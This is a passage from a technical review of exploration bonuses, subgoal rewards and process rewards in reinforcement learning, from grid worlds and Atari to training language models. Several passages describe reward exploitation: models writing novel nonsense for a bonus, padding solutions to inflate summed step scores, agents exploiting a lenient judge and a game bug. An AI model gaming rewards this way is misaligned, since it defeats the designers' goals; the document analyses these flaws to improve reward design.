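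E3B rewards the agent at every step, whereas NovelD rewards only some first visits. This difference hardly mattered when the agent was rewarded only for success, but it did when the agent already had the progress reward. With the progress reward, E3B lowered the average success rate of the five networks with memory from 49 to 39 per cent, while NovelD raised it slightly to 51 per cent. NovelD brought a clear gain for GatedDeltaNet, from 67 to 82 per cent.

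One explanation is that a bonus at every step keeps interfering with a useful task reward, but the bonuses also differed in size. When the task rewarded only success, E3B's bonus averaged about 0.021 per step and NovelD's about 0.002. Over a full episode of 128 steps, these add up to about 2.6 and 0.26, before discounting. Success is worth only 1, so E3B could make exploring for a long time more valuable than reaching the goal.

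The experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus's timing from that of its size, but size clearly matters. Raising the weight of E3B from 0.03 to 0.1 cut the success rate after 5 million steps from about 22 per cent to zero in the two networks that had responded best to it. The test at the higher weight used only one run per network, but the drop was much larger than the usual variation between runs.

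The timing of the bonuses also makes the penalty results harder to interpret. Per step, E3B's bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty, while NovelD's averaged only 0.3 times. Both restored learning, so the researchers conclude that a bonus does not have to outweigh the penalty. But NovelD concentrates its reward on a few steps. If it rewarded fewer than about three steps in ten, the average reward on those steps would still exceed the penalty for leaving the path.

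### The same changes in MemoryS13

The penalty and the reward for familiar tiles hurt performance much less in MemoryS13. GRU, LSTM and RetNet performed at chance with or without them, and E3B still raised all three to between 86 and 99 per cent. GatedDeltaNet and Mamba-2 mostly stayed well above chance without a bonus. Malegaonkar and colleagues say performance didn't collapse because the agent has no safe place to wait, but one action in this task carries no penalty, so an agent could avoid the penalty by repeating it. A more likely reason is that a guess at the junction earns the full reward half the time. The agent soon learns that going there is worth the small penalty for moving, whereas in MysteryPath it may never receive a reward.

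The researchers didn't try a progress reward in MemoryS13, so their evidence that a bonus can interfere with a helpful task reward comes from MysteryPath alone. The environments also differ in several ways, so comparisons within MysteryPath are stronger evidence than comparisons between environments.

The study is also small in scale, although its runs took about 16,800 GPU hours. It covers simple environments with a few discrete actions, one learning algorithm (PPO) and two episodic bonuses. It leaves out lifelong bonuses and Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In every run with a bonus, the agent learned a single policy from the sum of the task reward and the bonus, so any habits it picked up while exploring could carry over into the tests.

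## Can exploration be kept apart from the policy that does the task?

Adding the bonus to the task reward gives one policy two jobs: finding rewards the agent has never seen and collecting the ones it knows. The balance between them depends on a weight λ, which the designer normally fixes before training:

combined reward = task reward + λ × bonus

Suppose an agent already knows how to get a task return of 1, and exploring a new region instead would bring a bonus return of 10. The agent will explore if λ is above 0.1 and stay if λ is below 0.1. Exploring is the right choice if the region contains a task return of 50 but not if it contains nothing useful, and the agent can't tell from its experience so far which is true.

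Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried several weights for the RND bonus on a selection of Atari games and found none that helped consistently. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved the score on James Bond but lowered it on Yars' Revenge. James Bond is considered easy to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one, so a game's difficulty doesn't reliably indicate the right weight.

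An agent that learns one value function from the sum of the task reward and the bonus keeps valuing states for bonuses that have since shrunk. Lowering the bonus weight λ changes only the rewards the agent receives afterwards. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, warn that such an agent may explore too much or get stuck moving between neighbouring states. They instead learn one value function, Q, from the task reward and another, U, from the bonus, and choose actions that maximise Q + κU. Setting κ to 0 stops exploration immediately, without retraining.

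Separating exploration from the task policy should keep the bonus from changing which policy is optimal, because the task policy's reward no longer includes the bonus. It is less clear whether this would prevent stalled learning, or help when the bonus carries no information about the task.

### Policies that take turns

*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* (SID; Zhang, Wetzel and colleagues, 2019) trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the bonus alone. A scheduler divides each episode into up to eight stretches and picks a policy at random for each. Both policies learn from a shared memory, so the task policy can learn from any task reward the exploring policy finds. None of the more elaborate schedulers tested in the paper consistently beat random choice.

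One test of SID used a maze where the agent starts between two corridors. One contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other has a single reward of 1 at its far end. Agents trained on the sum of task and exploration rewards were easily distracted by the apples. SID was the only method that learned to reach the distant reward in every run, though there were only three runs. The apples are part of the task reward and don't change the best policy, but they can stall learning. SID's exploring policy ignores them while it is in control.

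SID also used a new bonus, successor feature control, which measures how much a step changes the states the agent can expect to visit later. This bonus tends to be largest at bottlenecks. Taking turns also helped agents with ICM and RND bonuses in the apple maze, so the new bonus does not fully explain the result.

Taking turns did not help those two bonuses in a harder maze, where the only way out of each room was a small gap at the point of a V-shaped wall. One of three ICM agents solved this maze with summed rewards, and none did with SID. Before the first success, the task policy has nothing to learn from and acts at random, so the agent spends about half its time moving at random. With the bottleneck bonus, SID solved the maze in all three runs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random moves are useful if they start from a doorway, because they can carry the agent into the next room.

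SID therefore still depends on a good bonus. An exploring policy that watches a noisy television would waste about half of every episode, although the task policy would not learn to watch it. SID also needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions another policy chose.

### A second value function for rare states

A count bonus can be short-sighted even without a competing task reward. Suppose an agent in the corner of a grid has pushed against each of the two walls once and moved down once or twice. A rule that uses only the counts for the current state favours pushing against a wall again. But moving down is more useful if there are untried actions further down.

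Parisi, Tateo and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Term Visitation Value for Deep Exploration in Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate function W, which estimates how much unfamiliar territory an action will lead to. In one version, each action earns W a reward of

√(2 log N(s)/n(s,a))

where N(s) is the number of actions the agent has taken in state s, and n(s,a) is how often it chose action a. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

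Q(s,a) + κ(1 − γ_w)W(s,a)

The discount factor γ_w sets how far into the future W extends, and it can differ from the task's discount factor. At γ_w = 0, the rule uses only the immediate counts.

Wahab and colleagues also observed that an ordinary bonus raises an action's value only after the agent has taken it, so the agent may neglect untried actions. Parisi and colleagues therefore start W high enough to make untried actions attractive, which requires the designer to know the rough range of possible task values.

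The tests covered six small environments, with 20 runs each. With short episodes and task values starting at zero, the method found the best policy in every run. The largest environment was a 50-by-50 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. Rewards of 500 and 10,000 lay behind the wall, and none of the other methods learned to reach even the smaller one. An agent with an ordinary count bonus saw 45 per cent of the grid. However, when all the methods started with high task values, most of the others matched the new method in a taxi task, so part of its advantage comes from its built-in optimism.

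In a task that requires N correct moves in a row, the learning time also grew more slowly, roughly as N^2.5 compared with N^3 for an ensemble-based method. Doubling N therefore multiplied the learning time by about 5.7 instead of 8.

The method keeps exploration from changing the optimum that Q learns, and W steers the agent away from dead ends where exploration would stall. But W still treats every unfamiliar state as equally worth visiting. The agents visited every state in all six environments, which is feasible in a small grid but not in an environment full of irrelevant detail. The tests also used exact counts. Parisi and colleagues expect pseudo-counts to work in larger environments but did not test them.

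### Lowering the bonus when the task reward suffices

Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) still aims to maximise the sum of task reward and bonus, but requires the policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task reward alone. The bonus then only affects the choice among policies that are equally good at the task.

The program doesn't know the best possible task return, so it trains a second policy on the task reward and uses that policy's return as the standard. The mixed policy learns from

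(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

and the program adjusts α from time to time:

new α = α − β × (task return of mixed policy − task return of task-only policy)

Suppose β = 0.05, the mixed policy earns 6 and the task-only policy earns 10. Then α rises by 0.2, which gives the bonus less weight relative to the task reward. At α = 3, the task reward counts four times as much as at α = 0. If the mixed policy earns more than the task-only policy, exploration is helping and α falls.

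Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with the RND bonus on 61 Atari games, using at least five runs per game. They estimated the probability that each method would beat an agent trained only on the task reward.

| Comparison | Probability | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| RND beats task reward alone | 0.49 | 0.46 to 0.52 |
| EIPO with RND beats task reward alone | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.67 |

The result for plain RND matches the earlier finding by Ali Taïga and colleagues that gains and losses roughly cancel out. EIPO made the same bonus useful more often than not. It also had a 0.59 probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus weight shrank on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose during training, consistent with such a schedule, but in Carnival it fell towards the end and the score jumped.

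On the games where RND already beat the task reward alone, EIPO scored about the same as RND with normalized task rewards. Its main benefit is therefore preventing the bonus from hurting task performance. Decoupled-RND also trains two policies and keeps them similar, but it has no constraint on task return. It lost almost all of RND's advantage on these hard games, so having two policies is not enough by itself to keep that advantage.

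How well EIPO guards against a changed optimum depends on how well its task-only policy performs. If both policies earn zero task reward, the constraint has no effect, so the mixed policy can pursue an uninformative bonus. The method also assumes that the two policies stay similar, since each learns from the other's experience. In preliminary tests, the gains were less consistent with ICM than with RND, perhaps because the initial α and the step size β need to suit the bonus.

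### Using the bonus to find a direction for learning

Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, start from the observation that many algorithms improve a policy by following the gradient of its return, which is the direction of steepest improvement. When the agent almost never sees a reward, this gradient is close to zero. Their method, IRPO, replaces it with a surrogate gradient:

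1. It makes several copies of a base policy and gives each copy a different intrinsic reward.
2. It updates each copy five times using only that copy's intrinsic reward.
3. It measures how much task reward the updated copies earn, and how changes to their settings would increase it.
4. It uses the chain rule to work back through the five updates and find out how to change the base policy so that its updated copies would earn more task reward.
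5. It changes the base policy in that direction, giving more weight to the copies with higher task returns, and starts again.

For example, if three copies have task returns of 0, 0 and 0.5 and the weighting temperature is 0.1, the third copy gets about 98.7 per cent of the weight. A copy that spends its time watching a noisy television would have almost no influence, as long as another copy finds the task reward.

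The base policy can be bad at the task, because the updated copy is the policy that does the task. In a one-parameter version of an example from the paper, the task return is highest at θ = 0 and the intrinsic return at θ = −2. If each update closes a fifth of the gap between θ and −2, five updates leave 0.8⁵, or about a third, of the gap. The base policy settles near θ = 4.1, because five updates from there end at 0.

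Cho and Tran tested IRPO on nine tasks: two grid mazes, a four-room grid, two mazes for a rolling ball, three for a four-legged robot, and a robot arm reaching for a target. The intrinsic rewards encouraged the agent to spread out across the environment. With ten runs per task, IRPO reached the highest final performance on seven tasks and roughly tied with one or two other methods on the other two.

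One of the five alternatives, a newer version of RND, barely improved on PPO in the three grids and one ball maze, and learned nothing in the arm task. A hierarchical agent that learned skills from the same intrinsic rewards as IRPO, then chose between those skills, also failed in the arm task. IRPO succeeded there, so the way the agent used the rewards mattered. The comparison left out SID, EIPO and long-term visitation values, so it doesn't show whether IRPO improves on those older methods.

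IRPO needs many samples to explore. With six intrinsic rewards and five updates per copy, it collects 36 batches of experience for each change to the base policy, because each of the six copies needs five batches for its updates and one for measuring the result. PPO and two other methods without intrinsic rewards learned from fewer samples in several tasks, though often to a lower final level. IRPO took moderately more computing time than PPO, at 2.21 hours compared with 1.62 in a ball maze. With two updates per copy it explored too little, and with ten it learned more slowly without a better result.

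The intrinsic rewards no longer compete with the task reward, but they limit which policies IRPO can find. It can reach the best policy only if five intrinsic updates from some base policy would lead there. Switching to the ordinary gradient once the agent was earning rewards should have removed this limit, but it made performance worse. Learning can still stall if none of the copies finds a reward. Replacing the intrinsic rewards with random ones lowered performance in a grid maze but left it about the same in a ball maze, with more variation between runs.

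### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore does not train a policy on an exploration bonus. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) argue that exploration usually fails for two reasons. In detachment, the agent loses track of promising places it has already reached, for example because a novelty bonus fades too early. In derailment, the agent knows a route but its exploratory moves keep it from reaching the end. An agent that picks the wrong direction one time in twenty would complete a 100-move route in only 0.6 per cent of attempts.

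The program groups similar states into cells, such as game screens that look alike when shrunk, and stores the best route it has found to each cell. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a stored cell, favouring cells it has visited or chosen less often.
2. It returns to that cell, usually by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
3. It explores from there, using 100 mostly repeated random actions in Atari games.
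4. It stores any new cells, and replaces the route to a known cell if the new route is shorter or scores higher.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes one version of the first step, in which the program picks a cell with probability proportional to 1/(visits)^α. At α = 0.5, it is five times as likely to pick a cell with 4 visits as one with 100. A β/√N bonus has the same proportions, but here the visit counts only determine where the search continues.

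Ecoffet and colleagues compared these two uses of counts directly on a simulated robot arm, which had to place an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for success. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do this for all four shelves, including two behind latched doors. An agent with a count bonus, using the same cells, found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. It received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably. They attribute the failure mainly to derailment.

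The stored routes are fixed sequences of actions, which can fail if anything unexpected happens, so a second phase trains a policy using them as demonstrations. Training starts the agent near the end of a route and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. In the arm task, the resulting policies succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. These policies learn from the task reward, so the search for new cells can't change which policy is best.

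Go-Explore needs either a simulator that can return to a saved state or a policy that can travel back to stored cells. Ecoffet and colleagues built both versions, and the one with the policy averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge. But its cells used the agent's room, position and keys, so they relied on prior knowledge of what matters in the game. With such cells and a restorable simulator, the final policies scored 1,731,645, compared with 43,791 when the cells were based only on shrunken screens. Go-Explore needs well-chosen cells to avoid pursuing uninformative novelty, and a screen full of random noise would keep producing useless new cells.

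### Searching without cells

A newer method, Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), does not use cells. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) run many copies of the game at once, each mostly repeating one random action for a few steps. The program finds the surviving copy with the highest task reward, using RND's prediction error to break ties. Copies that have lost a life restart from that copy's state, and at longer intervals, all the copies in a group do too. If the whole group dies, the copies go back to earlier states and try again. The task reward is usually tied for long stretches, so the prediction error guides much of the search, and exploration failed when the researchers removed it.

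As in Go-Explore, a second phase turns the best routes into policies. The table gives average scores for methods that use no game-specific cells.

| Method | Use of novelty | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | added reward | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME | added reward | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight | added reward | about 14,517 | about 16,211 | about 2,328 |
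| Go-Explore | choosing where to restart | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU | choosing where to restart | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

Mhammedi and Cohan took the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the amount of training differs between methods. They claim to explore with a tenth of the usual experience, but that figure covers only the search. Each final policy for Montezuma's Revenge drew on ten searches of 400 million frames, and the second phase used far more experience than the searches. Even so, the margins on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! are too large for small differences in set-up to explain.

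GowU also shows a safer way to use a subgoal reward. In tasks where a simulated hand had to open a door, hammer in a nail or move a ball, the search gave a reward of 1 the first time the hand touched the object. The second phase trained only on the task reward, so it did not reward policies for just touching the object. The final policies succeeded in 95 to 100 per cent of trials.

However, separation doesn't correct a faulty task reward. The search exposed a previously unknown bug in Montezuma's Revenge, and the researchers had to mark an extra state as a failure so that the program wouldn't exploit it. The noisy television also remains a problem, because a copy watching it could keep winning the ties.

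Recent work still uses Go-Explore's archive of stored states. *TopoExplore* (2026) keeps the archive and the return step, and adds one term to the score for choosing cells. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) picks starting points from an archive by their reward rank and visit count. Having to restore earlier states is a serious restriction for a physical robot, but much less of one for a language model, which can reload the text up to the chosen point.

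## Do the same rewards help or mislead language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To train it by reinforcement learning, researchers treat the question and the text written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the typical task reward as zero until the text ends, when a checker scores the whole answer. For a maths problem, the checker can compare the final answer with the known solution. An agent that searches the web or operates a website may take many turns before a checker scores the result. The discount factor is commonly 1, so the reward does not shrink as the answer gets longer.

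Many recent experiments use a training method called GRPO or one of its variants, such as DAPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares each answer's reward r with the group's average μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − μ)/σ

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one of four answers is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The chain of twenty steps has the same problem, except that a language model can already answer many questions before this training begins.

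### A novelty bonus for correct solutions

Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, added an RND bonus to maths training. RND's two networks received the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The program averaged these over all the tokens of an answer, at three depths in the model, so each answer received a single novelty score. The reward was

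correctness + λ × novelty (correct answers only) + length penalty

The correctness reward is 1 or −1, and the length penalty lies between −1 and 0, so a correct answer earns at least 0 and a wrong one at most −1, whatever the value of λ. Punjwani and Goldblum report, without giving measurements, that training became unstable when wrong answers also earned the bonus, because the model could raise its reward by writing novel nonsense.

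Training runs covered three models of between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with bonus weights from 0.25 to 2 and three random seeds. Average maths accuracy was lower with the bonus than without it. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, averaged over five maths benchmarks, for a bonus weight of 0.5. The last column is for a method that keeps the bonus away from the final model.

| Model | Before training | Correctness reward only | Bonus added directly | Separate explorers |
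|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4% | 45.6% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1% | 62.6% | 62.2% | 66.5% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 34.8% |

The direct bonus lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, and the models still improved on their starting accuracy. The bonus made their answers more varied. On one maths competition, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem with the bonus and 8.5 without it. But the extra answers didn't help, since the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts also fell slightly in all three models.

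The models trained with the direct bonus also scored below their starting level on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions. The maths reward measures none of these abilities. The drops were modest. Punjwani and Goldblum suspect that longer training would make them larger, but did not test this.

### One model explores and another learns

Their alternative, Exploration-Distillation, gives the two jobs to separate copies of the model:

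1. It trains one copy, the explorer, with the novelty bonus.
2. It keeps the explorer's solutions that are correct, finish within a length limit and do not repeat themselves in a loop. It then takes only the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. It trains a second copy, the student, to imitate these solutions.
4. It trains the student further by reinforcement learning, with no novelty bonus.

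As in Go-Explore, the final policy learns from what the search found but never receives the reward that guided the search. One round of this method raised Qwen3-1.7B to 48.9 per cent with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates as ordinary training. Ordinary training with four times as many updates reached 47.3 per cent. Spreading the original budget over several rounds and parallel explorers gave the 51.8 per cent in the table.

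Separation alone was not enough. On the maths competition, ordinary training scored 50.1 per cent. A student that imitated unfiltered solutions before reinforcement learning scored 49.8, as did one that imitated filtered solutions but had no reinforcement learning. A student that imitated filtered solutions and then had reinforcement learning scored 52.8.

Novelty also helped only up to a point. At a novelty weight of 2, the explorer gave an average of 23.6 different answers per problem, but its student gave only 7.9, fewer than after ordinary training. Students did best when the explorer's novelty weight was about 0.5.

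How much of the gain came from novelty is harder to determine. A model can improve by imitating its own filtered solutions even if nothing encouraged it to explore. The students' reinforcement learning also used a fifth of the learning rate of ordinary training. When Punjwani and Goldblum replaced RND with two other novelty measures, one of them closely related to E3B, the single-round students scored 47.4 and 48.1 per cent. The method therefore doesn't depend on RND, but these results are also consistent with much of the gain coming from filtering and retraining.

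### Adding novelty after comparing the answers

Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, also paid a novelty bonus only for correct answers, but their model improved. Their program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The novelty score is 1 minus the answer's greatest similarity to any other answer to the same question, including earlier ones. The program adds this score after GRPO has compared the rewards:

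final advantage = (r − μ)/σ + weight × novelty

The order matters when, for example, all four answers in a group are correct and their novelty bonuses are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05. If the program adds the bonuses to the rewards before computing the advantages, the advantages are −0.58 for the first three answers and 1.73 for the last, the same as when three answers were wrong. Training would then discourage three correct solutions for being slightly less unusual. If the program adds the bonuses afterwards with a weight of 1, the advantages are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.05, so training wouldn't discourage any of the correct answers.

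On six maths benchmarks, this bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 47.1 per cent with GRPO to 51.1 per cent. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose, from 66.4 to 70.6 per cent, so here the extra variety included new correct solutions.

The order of the two steps may explain why this bonus helped and the one tested by Punjwani and Goldblum did not. However, Punjwani and Goldblum's training skipped questions that the model always answered correctly, so they would have seen only milder versions of the problem in the example. They also compared their bonus with DAPO, which already includes a change that lets unlikely tokens become more common. Plain GRPO may lose more variety during training, leaving more for a bonus to restore. The experiments also used different novelty measures and amounts of training, and neither isolates any of these causes.

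A bonus for correct answers can't help with a question that the model always gets wrong. For these questions, ExTra saves a partial solution and later has the model continue from it, much as Go-Explore returns to a stored state. It saves the partial solution with the lowest average uncertainty about the next token. Used alone, this method raised accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 1.2 points. Combined with the novelty bonus, it raised the two measures by 4.9 and 6.8 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that the bonus provides a wider range of partial solutions. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method produced smaller gains of 1.0 and 2.6 points.

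### A novelty bonus for search results

A novelty bonus can also reward what an agent finds instead of what it writes. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches in a row, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The task reward was 1 for a correct answer. One version added a bonus of 0.1 if no other attempt in the same training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs, even if the answer was wrong.

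Each agent had 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions. The original model answered 77 correctly at least once, the agent trained on the task reward alone answered 81, and the agent trained with the novelty bonus answered 78.

This is weak evidence against the bonus, because a computer fault stopped training for the agent with the bonus after 700 of 1,000 steps, while the other agent completed them all. The agent without the bonus had also scored 78 at step 850, so the difference could come from the missing training. The researchers call the result indicative rather than definitive.

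They also suggest why the bonus might have had little to add. Over 64 attempts at a question, the original model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches, and training on the task reward raised this to about 45. The agent seemed to improve mostly by making better use of the paragraphs it found, which more varied searching would not help with.

### Who writes the subgoals?

Subgoal rewards for language models are often called milestone rewards. As in a maze, something has to identify the subgoals. A language model can write them in words, using what it already knows about websites or research.

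Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Gemini-2.5-pro to write subgoals for tasks on websites. If the task is to review a to-do list on the software site GitLab and open the first item, the subgoals are to log in, go to the list, review it and open the item. Gemini also checks which subgoals an attempt has completed. The program converts this into a progress score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a successful attempt, and trains a network, P, to predict the score from the current page and the actions so far. Their training method, MiRA, then adds a reward of

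α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where α sets the size of the reward. If predicted progress rises from 0.33 to 0.50, the agent earns 0.17α, and it loses the same amount if progress falls back. This resembles potential-based shaping, but without the discount factor or the rule that the final potential is zero. An attempt that fails with a predicted progress of 0.67 keeps the reward for getting that far, so the usual guarantee does not apply. Wang and colleagues say that they chose a practical form of shaping over the strict one.

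Training that included a progress reward raised the success rate of Gemma3, a model with 12 billion parameters, from 6.4 to 43.0 per cent on 165 website tasks. Most of that gain came from other parts of the training. Imitating demonstrations raised the rate to 30.9 per cent, and reinforcement learning without the progress reward raised it to about 35 per cent. The progress reward added the remaining 8 points or so.

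It also changed how the agent failed. The share of attempts that got stuck partway fell from about 33 per cent after imitation to 21 per cent, while the share that stopped with a wrong result rose to about 31 per cent. Wang and colleagues saw more wrong stops in all their trained agents. They attribute this to the large reward for finishing successfully and to an automatic judge that often accepts the right page without checking the details of the answer. The judge's leniency is a fault in the task reward, and an agent that got better at reaching the final page would exploit it more easily.

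The subgoals were useful but imperfect. About 21 per cent of attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task, and about 40 per cent of successful attempts skipped at least one. The progress reward also gives no guidance to an agent that can't reach the first subgoal.

### Paying for facts and penalising mistakes

Luo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *InfoFlow*, applied subgoal rewards to questions that require long searches. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, supplied the subgoals, which were intermediate facts such as the name of a person or place. It also gave each subgoal a weight for its importance, with the weights for a question adding up to 1. The reward for an attempt was

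final result + 0.3 × total weight of the subgoals found

where the final result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An agent that finds facts with a total weight of 0.6 but answers wrongly earns 0.18. It can't earn more than 0.3 without a correct answer, and finding a fact twice earns nothing extra. But the bonus can still change which strategy is best. A strategy that always finds every fact and answers correctly half the time earns 0.8 on average. One that finds a quarter of the weight but answers correctly 60 per cent of the time earns only 0.675.

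Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, let the agent write its own subgoals as it works. If such an agent earned a reward for each subgoal it completed, it could set itself easy ones. HIPIF avoids this by using only penalties:

score for a step = final result − penalties for that step

HIPIF takes reward away from the agent if it names an object that isn't there in a subgoal, repeats an action and gets the same result, or formats its output incorrectly. In successful attempts, the agent also loses reward for any subgoal that ended with a failed action. On the invisible path, a penalty for mistakes made agents stay on safe tiles. HIPIF's penalty for repeating an action with the same result discourages that kind of waiting.

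The table compares each method trained with an added reward to the same method trained on the final result alone. The HIPIF tests used text descriptions of household tasks, so they are less like web browsing than the other two.

| Method | Who writes the subgoals | Added reward | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRA | Gemini-2.5-pro | change in predicted progress | website tasks | about 35% | 43.0% |
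| InfoFlow, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-V3 | weighted share of facts found | long searches | 21.4% | 23.2% |
| HIPIF, 3 billion parameters | the agent | penalties only | household tasks | 90.3% | 96.1% |

The InfoFlow gain is about 15 questions out of 830, so chance could explain it. But the subgoal reward also raised the average on seven simpler question-answering tests from 44.9 to 46.2 per cent, and the score on another set of long searches from 44.5 to 47.8. HIPIF's penalties raised scores in two other text environments by 5.4 and 7.8 points.

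In both methods, another component mattered more than the added reward. When Luo and colleagues left out the initial training on successful searches, the long-search score fell from 23.2 to 10.2 per cent. When Diao and colleagues removed both the subgoals and the short summaries that replaced the record of each completed subgoal, the household score fell to 73.9 per cent. Dividing a long task into parts can therefore help an agent even when completing a part earns no reward.

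### Scoring every step of an answer

Another way to reward progress is to score each step of a solution. Yang and colleagues describe process reward models, which learn to do this from step-by-step human labels or from automatic estimates. A program can make an automatic estimate by sampling many completions of the same partial solution from a model. If six of eight completions reach the right answer, the estimated value is 0.75. This is a value function for text, and it has the familiar weakness that it provides no information if every completion fails. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that automatic estimates are often worse training labels than human judgements.

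A designer still has to combine the step scores into one reward, and adding them up can reward the wrong answer. In the table, the first two solutions end with the right answer, the third contains an error that makes its answer wrong, and the fourth stops before giving an answer.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
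| Same solution with four padding steps | as above, then 0.9 four times | 7.1 | 0.8 |
| Eight steps, one of them wrong | 0.9 seven times, 0.1 once | 6.4 | 0.1 |
| One safe remark, no answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

When the step rewards are summed, padding the correct solution doubles its reward, and the long solution with an error earns more than the short correct one. With a discount factor of 1, the extra steps count as much as the early ones. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct final answer would not change the order, because the short correct solution would earn 4.5 and the long one with an error would earn 6.4.

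Subtracting 1 from every score removes the gain from padding, but a model trained on this reward would then get a higher total by stopping early. The short correct solution now totals −0.5, while the single remark totals −0.05.

If a solution is scored by its weakest step, padding can't raise its score, and one serious error lowers the score no matter how many good steps surround it. But the single safe remark now scores highest, so the reward still needs to include whether the final answer is correct. Adding 1 for a correct answer gives 1.8 for the first two solutions, 0.95 for the remark and 0.1 for the solution with an error.

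The weakest-step rule also changes which steps get low returns. Each step's return is the lowest score from that step onwards. Suppose the fifth of eight steps contains an error and scores 0.1, while the others score 0.9. The first five steps then have a return of 0.1, and the last three have 0.9. If the return were the sum of those scores instead, the first step's return would be 6.4, and a model could learn to write more steps like it simply because many steps followed.

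However, this rule is sensitive to falsely low scores. If the scorer wrongly gives a low score to 5 per cent of good steps, it will make at least one such mistake in 23 per cent of five-step solutions and 64 per cent of twenty-step solutions. The reward would then favour short solutions even when a problem needs a long one.

Rewarding each step for the change in estimated value also prevents padding. If the estimate stays at 0.9 during four unnecessary steps, each earns 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. As in potential-based shaping, the total depends only on the first and last values, so using the checker's verdict as the last value keeps a mistaken estimate from deciding the result.

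### One false sign of progress

A single falsely high score can cause problems when a program rewards only new progress. In *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained simulated household robots to find and pick up objects. A language model divided each task into subgoals, and a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, estimated progress from the robot's camera. The added reward was the amount by which a new estimate exceeded the previous highest one.

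Suppose the model briefly misidentifies another object as the target, and its estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0.8, 0 and 0. If the robot then makes real progress to 0.5 and 0.8, it receives no reward, because neither estimate exceeds 0.9. The false estimate leaves almost no reward available for the rest of the attempt.

A similar reward for the car's greatest displacement worked in Mountain Car because the program could measure displacement exactly. When the same design relies on uncertain estimates, a momentary error has a lasting effect.

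After each attempt, Yong and colleagues correct the estimates by comparing each one with the median of its neighbours. In the example, the neighbours of 0.9 have a median of 0.15, so the program sets that estimate to zero. The rewards become 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0, and later progress can earn a reward again. The filter removes brief errors, but a mistake that lasts many frames would also raise the median and could go uncorrected.

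The program uses these progress rewards only to give the value function a good starting point, during the first 200,000 of up to 50 million steps. After that, the robot learns from the task reward and a small bonus for self-certainty, which is higher when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions. When the robot had to find an object by its use, such as something to sit on, it succeeded 79.7 per cent of the time with the task reward alone. Starting with the progress estimates raised this to 89.0 per cent, and adding the self-certainty bonus as well raised it to 90.1 per cent. When the robot had to fetch an object, the corresponding rates were 65.2, 68.0 and 70.7 per cent.

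Yong and colleagues gave the task reward 100 times the weight of the self-certainty bonus. They report that when the bonus had too large a weight, the robot's policy lost skills it had already learned and its performance collapsed.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Some of these results match the findings from grid worlds and Atari games. Bonuses added little in many games where the agent could already find the reward, and the same may be true of the search agent. Separating exploration from the final policy helped in both settings. The progress rewards for the web agents and on the invisible path both gave the agent feedback on which steps had been useful.

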